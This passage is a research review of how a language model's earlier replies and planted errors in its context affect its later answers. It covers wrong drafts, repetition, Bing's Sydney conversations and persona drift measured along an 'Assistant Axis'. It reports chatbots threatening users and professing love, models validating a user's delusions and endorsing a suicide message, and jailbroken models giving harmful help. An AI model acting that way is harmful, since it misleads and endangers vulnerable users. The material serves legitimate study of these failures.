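Thinking also lets a model do much more within one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many word values a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not reach that accuracy with two words. With thinking, GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed more than 2,100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 9,400 steps. The model reads much of its own earlier reasoning during such a calculation, so a long stretch of self-written text does not necessarily lead to more and more mistakes.

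### Wrong drafts and thinking models

Later work shows that thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 thinking models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. In some conditions, the prompt also contained one or two wrong solutions to the same problem, which the models had to check before writing their own.

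The wrong drafts lowered accuracy in most cases, including for two of the Qwen3 models that had seemed unaffected in the running-sum task. In the Game of 24, where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78 per cent of the puzzles without a draft, 43 per cent with one wrong draft and 25 per cent with two. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41 and then 30 per cent, though that set had only ten problems. GPT-5 lost much less, at most about six percentage points on any of the four mathematics sets.

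Cheng and colleagues removed the drafts' hidden reasoning and kept only the written solutions, and all 11 models had some form of training in reasoning. Earlier errors can therefore affect a model even when it has been trained to reason and the hidden reasoning behind those errors has been removed. Both explanations for the running-sum result could still be right, because the two tasks expose a model to different kinds of error.

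In the running sum, a wrong total from 50 turns ago has no bearing on the next addition, so it could do harm mainly by suggesting that wrong totals are normal in this transcript. A wrong draft also contains ideas about the problem the model has to solve, so a thinking model may be able to ignore a general pattern of failure and still adopt a particular bad idea. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to the Game of 24 and found that those written after a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than solutions written without one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that more than three quarters of seven models' wrong choices on a science test repeated a mistake already in the context.

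A model can recognise that a draft solution is wrong and still make a similar error. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. When the models themselves judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its accuracy without a draft.

Most of these drafts are not self-conditioning in the strict sense, because they appeared in the user's message and often came from other models. In one further experiment, GPT-OSS-20B answered a problem and then received its own previous answer as a draft, over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among answers it wrote independently became more accurate as the number of answers grew. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected by wrong drafts, so other models might not show the same decline.

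Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On the 2024 competition problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, still short of the 51.9 per cent it had reached without a draft before this training. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. This is a drawback in a long conversation, where most earlier replies may be worth building on.

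*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context also made thinking models write shorter reasoning and check their work less often. When the researchers added a line at the end of the reasoning proposing to check everything again, the models recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the line worked better without the extra text. The study did not vary the number of past errors, but it suggests that the habits that help thinking models catch mistakes may become less frequent as their input grows.

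### Agents that fail after an early mistake

An agent is a model that acts over many steps using software tools, so its early mistakes have more ways to cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. The runs came from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After reading the annotations, Sinha and colleagues estimated that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 48 per cent on ALFWorld and 33 per cent on WebShop resembled self-conditioning.

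Some of the descriptions are good examples of one error leading to another. In one ALFWorld run, an early summary left out which objects the agent had visited, and the omission carried over into later summaries. Others are more ambiguous. In a WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been continuing its own pattern, but an agent that did not know how to find the product would also fail repeatedly, even if it never read its earlier failures.

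The percentages are therefore weak evidence. The sample contained only failures, so it could not show how often an agent made an early mistake and recovered. Sinha and colleagues selected cases whose annotations described repeated mistakes or plans distorted by earlier errors, and they had no matching runs with a corrected history. They warn that judging whether a step in such a task is correct is subjective, and give this as a reason for using a controlled task.

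Errors can also spread because later steps use earlier results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which an agent leaves out a filter or records a wrong identifier, then relies on the faulty table or file. The agent can make no new mistakes after that and still give a wrong answer, much as Serval's counter increased correctly from a wrong number. In the annotations, this could easily be confused with self-conditioning in the narrower sense, although the agent has not become more likely to make mistakes.

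An agent's mistakes may also change the world outside the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier studies established self-conditioning using injected histories and no environment, so they could not separate the effect of a bad record from that of a bad situation. As its title states, removing an error from the history can do harm when the error's consequences remain. For example, if an agent has booked the wrong flight, deleting the booking from its history may stop it from repeating the mistake but also remove the information it needs to cancel the ticket.

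## Repeating earlier answers and adopting earlier stances

In the running-sum task, every turn called for a new total, so a model could not go wrong just by repeating an old answer. It can in other conversations, such as when a user asks the same question twice or asks for a better version of some code. The model may then give its earlier answer again because the text is there to copy, which doesn't require it to infer what kind of character is speaking.

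### Induction heads

Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue sequences that have already appeared in the input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes their behaviour with the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears.

Suppose the input contains "The cat sat on the mat" and, later, "The cat". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the head finds an earlier token that matches the current one, attends to the token after it, and raises the probability of that token, here "sat". Once the model has written "sat", the same steps favour "on", so the head can help reproduce a whole sentence.

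The rule works for any A and B, so it applies to false statements as readily as true ones. The match doesn't have to be exact. After "the cat sat on the mat", the words "The dog" can lead the model to predict "sat on the mat" again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally. If so, models may use some of the same mechanisms to copy text and to infer patterns, and we can only find out how far a pattern extends by observing a model's behaviour.

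Repetition can reinforce itself because each copy gives induction heads another match. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory in which these heads come to dominate the output, suppress other heads' contributions and concentrate nearly all the probability on a few tokens. It also cites *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) for evidence that two separate mechanisms sustain repetition, only one of which comes from in-context learning.

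Researchers still disagree about why models get stuck in loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on copying circuits with those based on repetitive training text, and says that nobody has yet compared them across many independently trained models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) located neurons associated with repetition. In Gemma-2B, these neurons were concentrated in some of the same layers as the induction heads, but in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B their layers did not match closely. Induction heads therefore plausibly contribute to a chat model's repetition of an earlier answer, but they are probably not the only cause.

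### Planted answers

*Pigeonholing* measured this kind of repetition in conversations. The researchers asked a question, inserted a wrong answer as the assistant's reply, and asked the question again. They repeated the exchange up to ten times with the same wrong answer, and the user never objected. In another version, the conversation had no earlier replies, and the user suggested the wrong answer when asking the question. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

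On programming problems, five earlier wrong replies lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 36 per cent on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45 per cent. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, the drops were 37 and 39 per cent. Each model was tested on 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first try, and the planted answer was its most common mistake. Because the model was already prone to error on these problems, the programming figures may not carry over to ordinary programming.

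The clearest evidence of copying comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The researchers picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong options. If the earlier replies had only made the model more error-prone, one third of its wrong answers would have matched the planted one by chance. The table gives the range across the seven open models.

| Wrong replies planted | Wrong answers identical to the planted one | Entropy of the answers, in bits |
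|---|---|---|
| None | 33% expected by chance | 0.58 to 1.30 |
| Two | 45 to 87% | 0.09 to 1.00 |
| Five | 65 to 94% | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| Ten | 75 to 99% | 0.00 to 0.48 |

Entropy measures how much a model's answers varied over 50 attempts at the same question. It is 2 bits if the model picks all four options equally often and zero if it always picks the same one. After ten planted replies, some models gave the planted answer almost every time.

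The first column of results allows a rough estimate of how much copying took place. If some wrong answers are copies and the rest are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a match rate of 75 per cent implies that about 63 per cent of the wrong answers were copies, and a rate of 99 per cent implies about 98 per cent. A general increase in carelessness would not favour the planted option over the other two, so it would not produce these figures.

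The model also repeated answers that contained no mistake. Entropy fell by similar amounts when the planted answer was correct. In a test with open-ended questions from real users, the researchers placed one of the model's own answers in the history five times. In 50 attempts at a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an average of 49 different texts without a history and eight with the repeated answer. When asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days, it gave the same answer word for word in 44 of the 50 attempts with the repeated answer. These replies were neither wrong nor out of character, so a change of persona cannot explain why the model repeated them.

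GPT-4.1 was much less affected: its average fell only from 48 different texts to 46. The set-up also encourages repetition more than most conversations would, because by the sixth request the history contains five cases of the same question getting exactly the same reply. A real user would probably have complained or rephrased the question.

### Opposite stances

*Pigeonholing* also tested the models' opinions, using 56 claims on disputed subjects such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. The models could answer only Y or N. With no conversation history, they gave their less common answer less than 5 per cent of the time. They gave it 28 per cent of the time when it appeared in the history as the assistant's own reply, and 18 per cent of the time when the user said they strongly believed it.

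The researchers conclude that a model can be more sycophantic toward earlier replies attributed to it than toward the user. Their comparison does not quite support this, because in the prompts they list, the assistant gives the opposite answer twice and the user states it only once. More repetition had stronger effects in the other experiments, so it may explain some or all of the difference.

### Copying and average accuracy

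Planting a mistake in the history shows how strongly a model copies, but not how much copying lowers accuracy in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time when it answers afresh. If the history already contains an answer, the model copies it half the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise answers afresh. Its accuracy after a planted wrong answer is therefore 35 per cent.

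If the model wrote the earlier answer itself, however, that answer was right 70 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy is then 85 per cent after a right answer and 35 per cent after a wrong one, and the average is unchanged:

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70

Copying makes both mistakes and correct answers last longer within a conversation. This resembles the result for an exact predictor, where self-conditioning left average accuracy unchanged. Copying lowers average accuracy only if the model copies wrong answers more than right ones, or if its earlier answers are worse than the ones it could now give.

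### Training on synthetic errors

*Pigeonholing* reports an attempt to reduce copying by training three small models on questions with planted mistakes, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Compared with the same training without the mistakes, this raised accuracy, averaged across models and tasks, by 43 per cent in relative terms when the test history contained wrong replies, and by 60 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer. The gains varied a great deal. On three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, with three wrong replies planted, Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy rose from 29 to 46 per cent, while Qwen3-4B's stayed at about 58 per cent.

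The training helped much less with the models' own mistakes. In this test, each model attempted a question three times in a row, with its earlier answers in the history. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5-3B scored 42 per cent with the new training and 41 per cent with ordinary training, while Qwen3-4B scored 54 and 53 per cent. Gemma-2-2B improved more, from 27 to 35 per cent. On questions about social situations, the differences were no larger than two percentage points.

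*Pigeonholing* explains this by distinguishing the ability to ignore a misleading history from the ability to solve the question. Ignoring the history restores the accuracy the model would have had without it, but doesn't help with questions the model got wrong because it did not know the answer.

The training may also have taught models to avoid whatever answer they found in the history, which would earn reward if every planted answer in training was wrong. Gemma-2-2B's results are consistent with this. After the new training, it answered 34 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly when the history contained three wrong replies, but only 14 per cent on a first attempt with no history. Ruling out one wrong option of four raises the accuracy of a guess from 25 to 33 per cent. But 14 per cent is below chance, so other problems, such as answers in the wrong format, probably explain some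 of the gap. A habit of avoiding earlier answers would do harm in conversations where most of them are right.

### Answers given too early

When a user explains a task bit by bit, the model's earlier answers are often worse than the best it could give now, because it wrote them with less information. Suppose an early answer is right 20 per cent of the time, and a fresh answer based on all the details would be right 90 per cent of the time. A model that copies the early answer half the time and answers afresh the other half would be right 55 per cent of the time.

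Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message, a method that Li and colleagues later used for their replay experiments. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

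Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models and found that scores were on average 39 per cent lower when a model received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when it received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, since models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95 per cent of their original score. In the longer conversations, models often attempted a full answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on the failed attempt.

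The pattern of the losses also suggests that early replies matter. A model's best runs on a task scored only 16 per cent lower than with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. We would expect this if the outcome depended heavily on whether the model happened to make a bad assumption early.

The two thinking models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, although thinking had protected Qwen3 models from earlier errors in the running-sum task. Replies from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. An early assumption about what the user wants is directly relevant to the later answer, as were the wrong drafts that misled thinking models.

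In a further test on four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues ended each conversation with a message that restated all the requirements. GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77 per cent, but it scored 91 per cent when it received the same requirements in one message with no earlier conversation. Since the last message contained everything the model needed, the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the user's messages and the added length as well as the model's replies.

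Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and deny that it reflects a lack of ability. This explanation is compatible with self-conditioning, because a model may misread an incomplete request and then treat its own reply as a record of what the user wanted.

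### Removing the earlier replies

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses this idea as an inequality. With U for all the user's messages so far and A for the model's earlier replies, it holds that, on average,

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

Huang and colleagues gave models mathematics problems revealed piece by piece. When they removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation, accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that recovered, the model had originally carried an invented detail through several turns, or had repeated a flawed argument until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

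Erasing a model's earlier replies does not help on every task, since coding scores fell when Li and colleagues did so. But a single reply can spoil a result. In 48 per cent of the 157 failed conversations they examined on tasks with a right or wrong result, replacing one particular reply turned the failure into a success.

In ordinary conversations, a model can often answer well without the exact text of its earlier replies. Huang and colleagues tested four models on logged chats, with GPT-5 judging the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly. With the full replies in the history, models tended to go over old material instead of answering the new message. Using summaries made their answers about a quarter shorter.

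In their most common type of carry-over, the model imitated an earlier reply instead of following the latest instruction. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version of the code. The model copied the format of its earlier reply rather than the exact words.

### Agents that imitate their own replies

A similar problem affects agents, whose replies often share a fixed layout. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that models treat their own earlier replies as worked examples to imitate. They found that as a model writes each token of a reply, it attends unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. They call the tendency "conversational inertia". As the conversation grew longer, the share of attention on earlier replies increased, while the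 share on the user's messages stayed roughly stable.

Shortening the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks. It scored 54 with the full history, 65 with only the last six rounds, and 69 when the software let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cleared all but the latest. The effect was largest in a maze, where an agent does badly if it keeps repeating the same moves. The three scores there were 39, 74 and 83.

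Clearing the history also removes what the agent has learned about its surroundings. GPT-4o-mini did better on household chores with the full history than with either shorter one. As with the sliding window in the running-sum task, the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the effect of imitation from that of length. Wan and colleagues therefore trained models to prefer the actions they chose after a short history over those they chose in the same situation after a long one. This reduced attention to matching positions more than attention to earlier replies in general. With the full history, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54 to 59, but Llama-3.1-8B's did not improve. The attention measurements are averages over all the heads in the final layer, so they are consistent with induction heads playing a role but do not identify any.

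### False claims that support earlier ones

A model may also make a new false claim to support an earlier mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then explained it with at least one false claim. For example, a model that has wrongly said a number is not prime may then invent factors for it. When the researchers presented these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. The models could therefore reject most of these claims, but still made them after giving a wrong answer.

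Copying does not explain the invented factors, since they appear nowhere in the input. A change of persona could explain them, but it isn't needed, because the second error follows naturally from the first regardless of persona, as in the Moon-landing conversation.

Those models are now old, but *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a related pattern in Qwen3 models. It compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio was 1.28 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 2.85 in the largest (8 billion).

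Unsupported claims might cluster because some answers cover topics the model knows little about. To control for this, the researchers kept only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. This control is incomplete, because a model may know about a person's childhood but not their career, and its errors would then cluster within a single answer without causing one another. The comparison between model sizes is also limited, because a small model that makes an unsupported claim 60 per cent of the time after a supported one cannot have a ratio above 1.67, however strongly its errors affect each other.

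### The same error under two labels

Models that stand by their earlier mistakes may do so because the text is labelled as the assistant's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply, which the model then continued. For example, when the reply to 1 + 1 began with "The answer is 3", a model might end it without comment, but when the user wrote the same sentence, the model explained that the answer was 2.

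Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower when an error was in the assistant's reply than when it was in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, which shows that the models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in under 5 per cent of cases after an error in its own reply, but in 79 per cent when "Wait" was added. Models trained to reason showed little difference between the two positions, and some did better when the error was in their own reply.

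Tsui traces the problem to post-training data, in which ordinary example replies almost never contain a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the gap by 76 per cent. Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two models that distinguishes the assistant's text from the user's. Moving the activations toward the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors.

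The headline figure is for errors that Tsui planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The remaining errors may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge.

The two conditions also differ in more than the label, because the model is partway through its own reply in one and starting a new reply in the other. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role and does not claim that models recognise text they wrote. An error from three turns ago falls between the two conditions, because it has the assistant's label but the model is starting a new reply. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) comes closer to this case by placing a finished but wrong solution in an earlier assistant turn and then having the user ask for the final answer. But the planted turn includes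 a claim that the calculation has been checked, and the user almost invites the model to repeat the wrong answer.

The results in *Pigeonholing* suggest that putting a mistake in the user's message, rather than in the model's own replies, does not reliably protect the model from error. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5-3B answered 17 per cent of questions correctly after three wrong replies of its own and only 7 per cent after one wrong suggestion from the user. Qwen3-4B did better after the user's suggestion, with 36 per cent correct compared with 17 per cent after its own wrong replies. A mistake in a user's message may be easier for the model to correct, but it may also lead the model to agree with the user. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model check its work in a fresh session, where the work arrives as outside input, but did not measure whether presenting it that way is what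 helps.

### The same letter or the same opinion

The list of claims in *Pigeonholing* would allow a sharper test of whether a model is repeating an earlier letter or an earlier opinion. It contains pairs of opposites, such as "College athletes should be paid salaries" and the same sentence with "not". Suppose the history contains the answer N to the first claim, and the user then asks about the second. A model that copies the letter will answer N again, while one that continues the opinion will answer Y.

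Even a consistent opinion would not show that the persona had changed, since a helpful assistant can hold a view about college sport. To show a change of persona, the earlier answer would have to affect behaviour on logically unrelated subjects, as the examples of reckless advice did for Gemini. *Pigeonholing*, Laban and colleagues, and Tsui all tested models on the same question or task as the earlier mistake. Copying explains the repeated options and identical texts, and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier statements explains the false explanations and the answers built on early assumptions. None of these results requires persona inference, but the tests could not have detected it if it was also happening.

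## Off-persona replies in conversations with users

### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft began letting the public try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, chatted with it for about two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. It also said that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. These replies were much further from the Assistant persona than a repeated answer or an arithmetic mistake.

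Roose had encouraged some of this. He brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. But the chatbot kept declaring its love after he tried to change the subject. When he asked for help choosing a garden rake, it gave him ordinary advice and then went back to asking for his love. A question about rakes does not call for such a reply, so the earlier conversation probably influenced it. That conversation included both Roose's provocations and the chatbot's own declarations, and we cannot determine from the transcript alone which mattered more.

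In a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions it could become repetitive or respond to provocation in an unintended tone. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages. It did not list the model's own earlier replies as a cause. On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five questions and answers, after which the user had to start again with an empty history. It later relaxed the limit. Such a limit could help whatever the cause, because a short session contains less text, fewer provocations and fewer strange replies.

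### Measuring distance from the Assistant

To follow a change like this turn by turn, researchers need a measure of how far each reply is from the Assistant persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one from the activations of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle, and asked 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. With five versions of the instruction, this gave 1,200 responses per role. They kept the responses in which the model had taken on the role and averaged the activations over their tokens. They also collected responses from the model in its default state. The Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages:

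v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto v, which measures how far that activation lies in the direction of v. A high value means the activations resemble those of the default Assistant, and a low value means they resemble those of other characters.

Lu and colleagues found roughly the same direction without specifying which character was the Assistant. They searched for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant lay very close to the reviewer and consultant end.

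Steering the models along the axis also changed what they wrote. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made all three models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character.

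A falling position on the axis shows that a model is leaving its default Assistant persona, but not which character has replaced it or whether the model has become dangerous. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

### Drift in therapy and philosophy

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. For each subject, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model. Other language models played the users, working from short profiles such as a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism. The researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the simulated user to check that the results did not depend on one of them.

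All three models moved away from the Assistant in the therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user. They stayed within the Assistant's normal range in the coding conversations. They were mostly stable in the writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users had asked it to write in particular literary voices.

The models had no system prompt, which rules out one of the four possible causes of drift, instructions losing their influence. The number of turns alone cannot explain the drift, because coding conversations had the same limit and remained stable. That leaves the user's messages and the model's own replies.

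Some of the gap between subjects may exist from the start of the conversations rather than come from drift. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the main direction of variation among the roles, some therapy and philosophy conversations started lower rather than falling. The simulated users had instructions to act naturally but "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior". People checked that the transcripts seemed natural, but real users with the same problems might press a model less. The three models are also fairly small by current standards, and none used reasoning.

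The change can become serious in individual conversations. In one, a user discussed consciousness with Qwen, which at first hedged about whether it was aware. The user kept objecting that there was more to it than pattern matching, and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen eventually replied that the user was not losing touch with reality and was a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In another, Llama at first answered a distressed user cautiously, later claimed a special bond with them, and finally endorsed a message that suggested suicide.

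Qwen's reply about losing touch with reality agreed with the user and also fit what Qwen had been writing for several turns. Sycophancy and self-conditioning would both make such a reply more likely.

### The latest message and the previous reply

To find out what determines a reply's position, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages for each model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used those numbers to predict the position of the next reply. The messages explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only about 10 per cent of the variation in its change from the previous reply.

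Replies tended to be close to the Assistant persona when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit, and far from it when users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or demanded that the model describe its inner experience. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on the model's previous position. If so, self-conditioning would play a small part in the drift. However, they add the important qualification that the user's message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

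A user who receives a strange or intimate reply is likely to answer it in kind. The latest message then carries information about the model's previous reply, and a regression that uses only the message gives the message credit for both. A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the problem can be. Let a_t be the position of the reply at turn t, and let u_t be a score that summarises the user's message just before it, with both scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Suppose that

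a_t = βu_t + λa_{t−1} + noise

u_t = ρa_{t−1} + noise

Here β is the effect of the latest message. The effect of the previous position when the message stays fixed is λ, which is the part that represents self-conditioning. The third number, ρ, measures how closely the user's message follows the model's previous reply. Two very different sets of values give almost the same regression results:

| | β | λ | ρ | R² for the next position | R² for the change |
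|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-conditioning | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Strong self-conditioning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the previous position matters as much as the message, but the message alone still appears to explain most of the outcome. The message predicts the change poorly in both rows because it is related to both the previous reply and the next one, so much of what it predicts cancels out when one position is subtracted from the other. The reported figures are therefore compatible with either no self-conditioning or a good deal of it.

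The second row also shows that strong self-conditioning does not necessarily make departures grow. If a reply falls one unit below the average and the user's next messages stay the same, the next three replies fall short by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 units. If users react as in the example, the shortfall shrinks by only about a fifth per turn, so the departure lasts much longer. In this model, departures grow by themselves only if λ is greater than one.

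Adding the previous position to the regression would distinguish the two rows. In real conversations, the regression might still mislead, because the user's earlier messages also remain in the input and affect both replies. Comparing injected histories while keeping the user's messages fixed would avoid this problem.

Lu and colleagues came close to this test when they tried to prevent drift. Their method, activation capping, works on the activation h at each token:

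h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis. If the projection falls below a chosen floor τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a floor near the Assistant's average position, capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen no longer supported the user's theories, and Llama recognised the signs of distress.

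The replays produced two sets of replies to the same user messages. But capping stayed on throughout, so it affected the final reply both directly and through the earlier replies. To isolate the effect of the earlier replies, someone could generate the final reply without capping, once after the original replies and once after the capped ones.

### Harmful answers after a role

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether a reply's distance from the Assistant predicts harmful conduct in the next reply. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it received a harmful question, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack. They paired each of the 2,750 first turns with 440 such questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation had a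 magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

The role prompt probably stayed in the input, so the first off-persona reply may not have caused the worse one. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they removed the prompt, but they say they continued the conversation, which would normally leave it in place. A model told to be a demon would then still have had that instruction when it received the harmful question, and might have answered the same way without its first reply. The reply itself added little information about who was speaking, since requested role-play is weak evidence of a persona. Deleting the role prompt after the first turn while keeping the reply would show how much the reply contributed.

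In one jailbroken conversation, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen answered several unethical requests in that role, far from the Assistant on the axis. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen's position rose back into the Assistant's range, even though the history still contained the jailbreak and the unethical replies. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests.

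This counts against the idea that a model which has left the Assistant persona stays away or moves further. But the recovery was partial. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the researchers' harmful questions. Compliance in half of the runs is far above that, so the history seems to have still influenced the model after its position on the axis looked normal. The jailbreak message could explain this as easily as Qwen's own replies.

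### Coding sessions and filler text

The coding conversations that kept models close to the Assistant had at most 15 turns, but programmers may work with an agent for hours. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied hours-long sessions in *CONTEXTECHO*. Their main example, from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

At 12 points in this session, the researchers copied the conversation and added a request to set the coding task aside for one brief, unrelated question. They discarded each copy afterward so that one question could not affect the next. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual manner. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the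 average score after the real transcript.

When asked for its favourite programming language after the filler, the tested model said it had no preferences, which scored 3. After the coding session it chose Python, which scored 0. On five such questions about the model and coding, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real transcript. Models from the same company differed widely, with a gap of 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

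These figures do not measure self-conditioning, because all 23 models read a transcript from the same Claude session. Ding and colleagues state that drift from a model's own transcripts remains untested for all 23. The comparison with filler rules out the amount of text as the explanation, but it cannot isolate the effect of the agent's replies, because filler also replaces the programmer's messages and the output of the software tools. Any of the three could have made a direct answer seem more natural.

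Further results suggest that the models were responding to coding material in general. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts from unrelated sessions had similar effects to the real one. Across 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first point measured and then declined slightly, whereas it would probably have grown if the models had been building up evidence about one particular speaker. Most of these tests gave the model a fixed amount of recent text, so the history was no longer at later points, but the pattern was the same when the researchers included the whole history. The gap also hardly changed when the coding software replaced older parts of a conversation with a summary.

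Choosing Python may not count as a departure from the Assistant persona. Models answered questions about their identity much as before, so they still presented themselves as AI assistants. Their tone and their willingness to state a preference changed. The size of the change depends on who judges it. In the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but a panel of five judges disagreed even about whether the gap was positive or negative.

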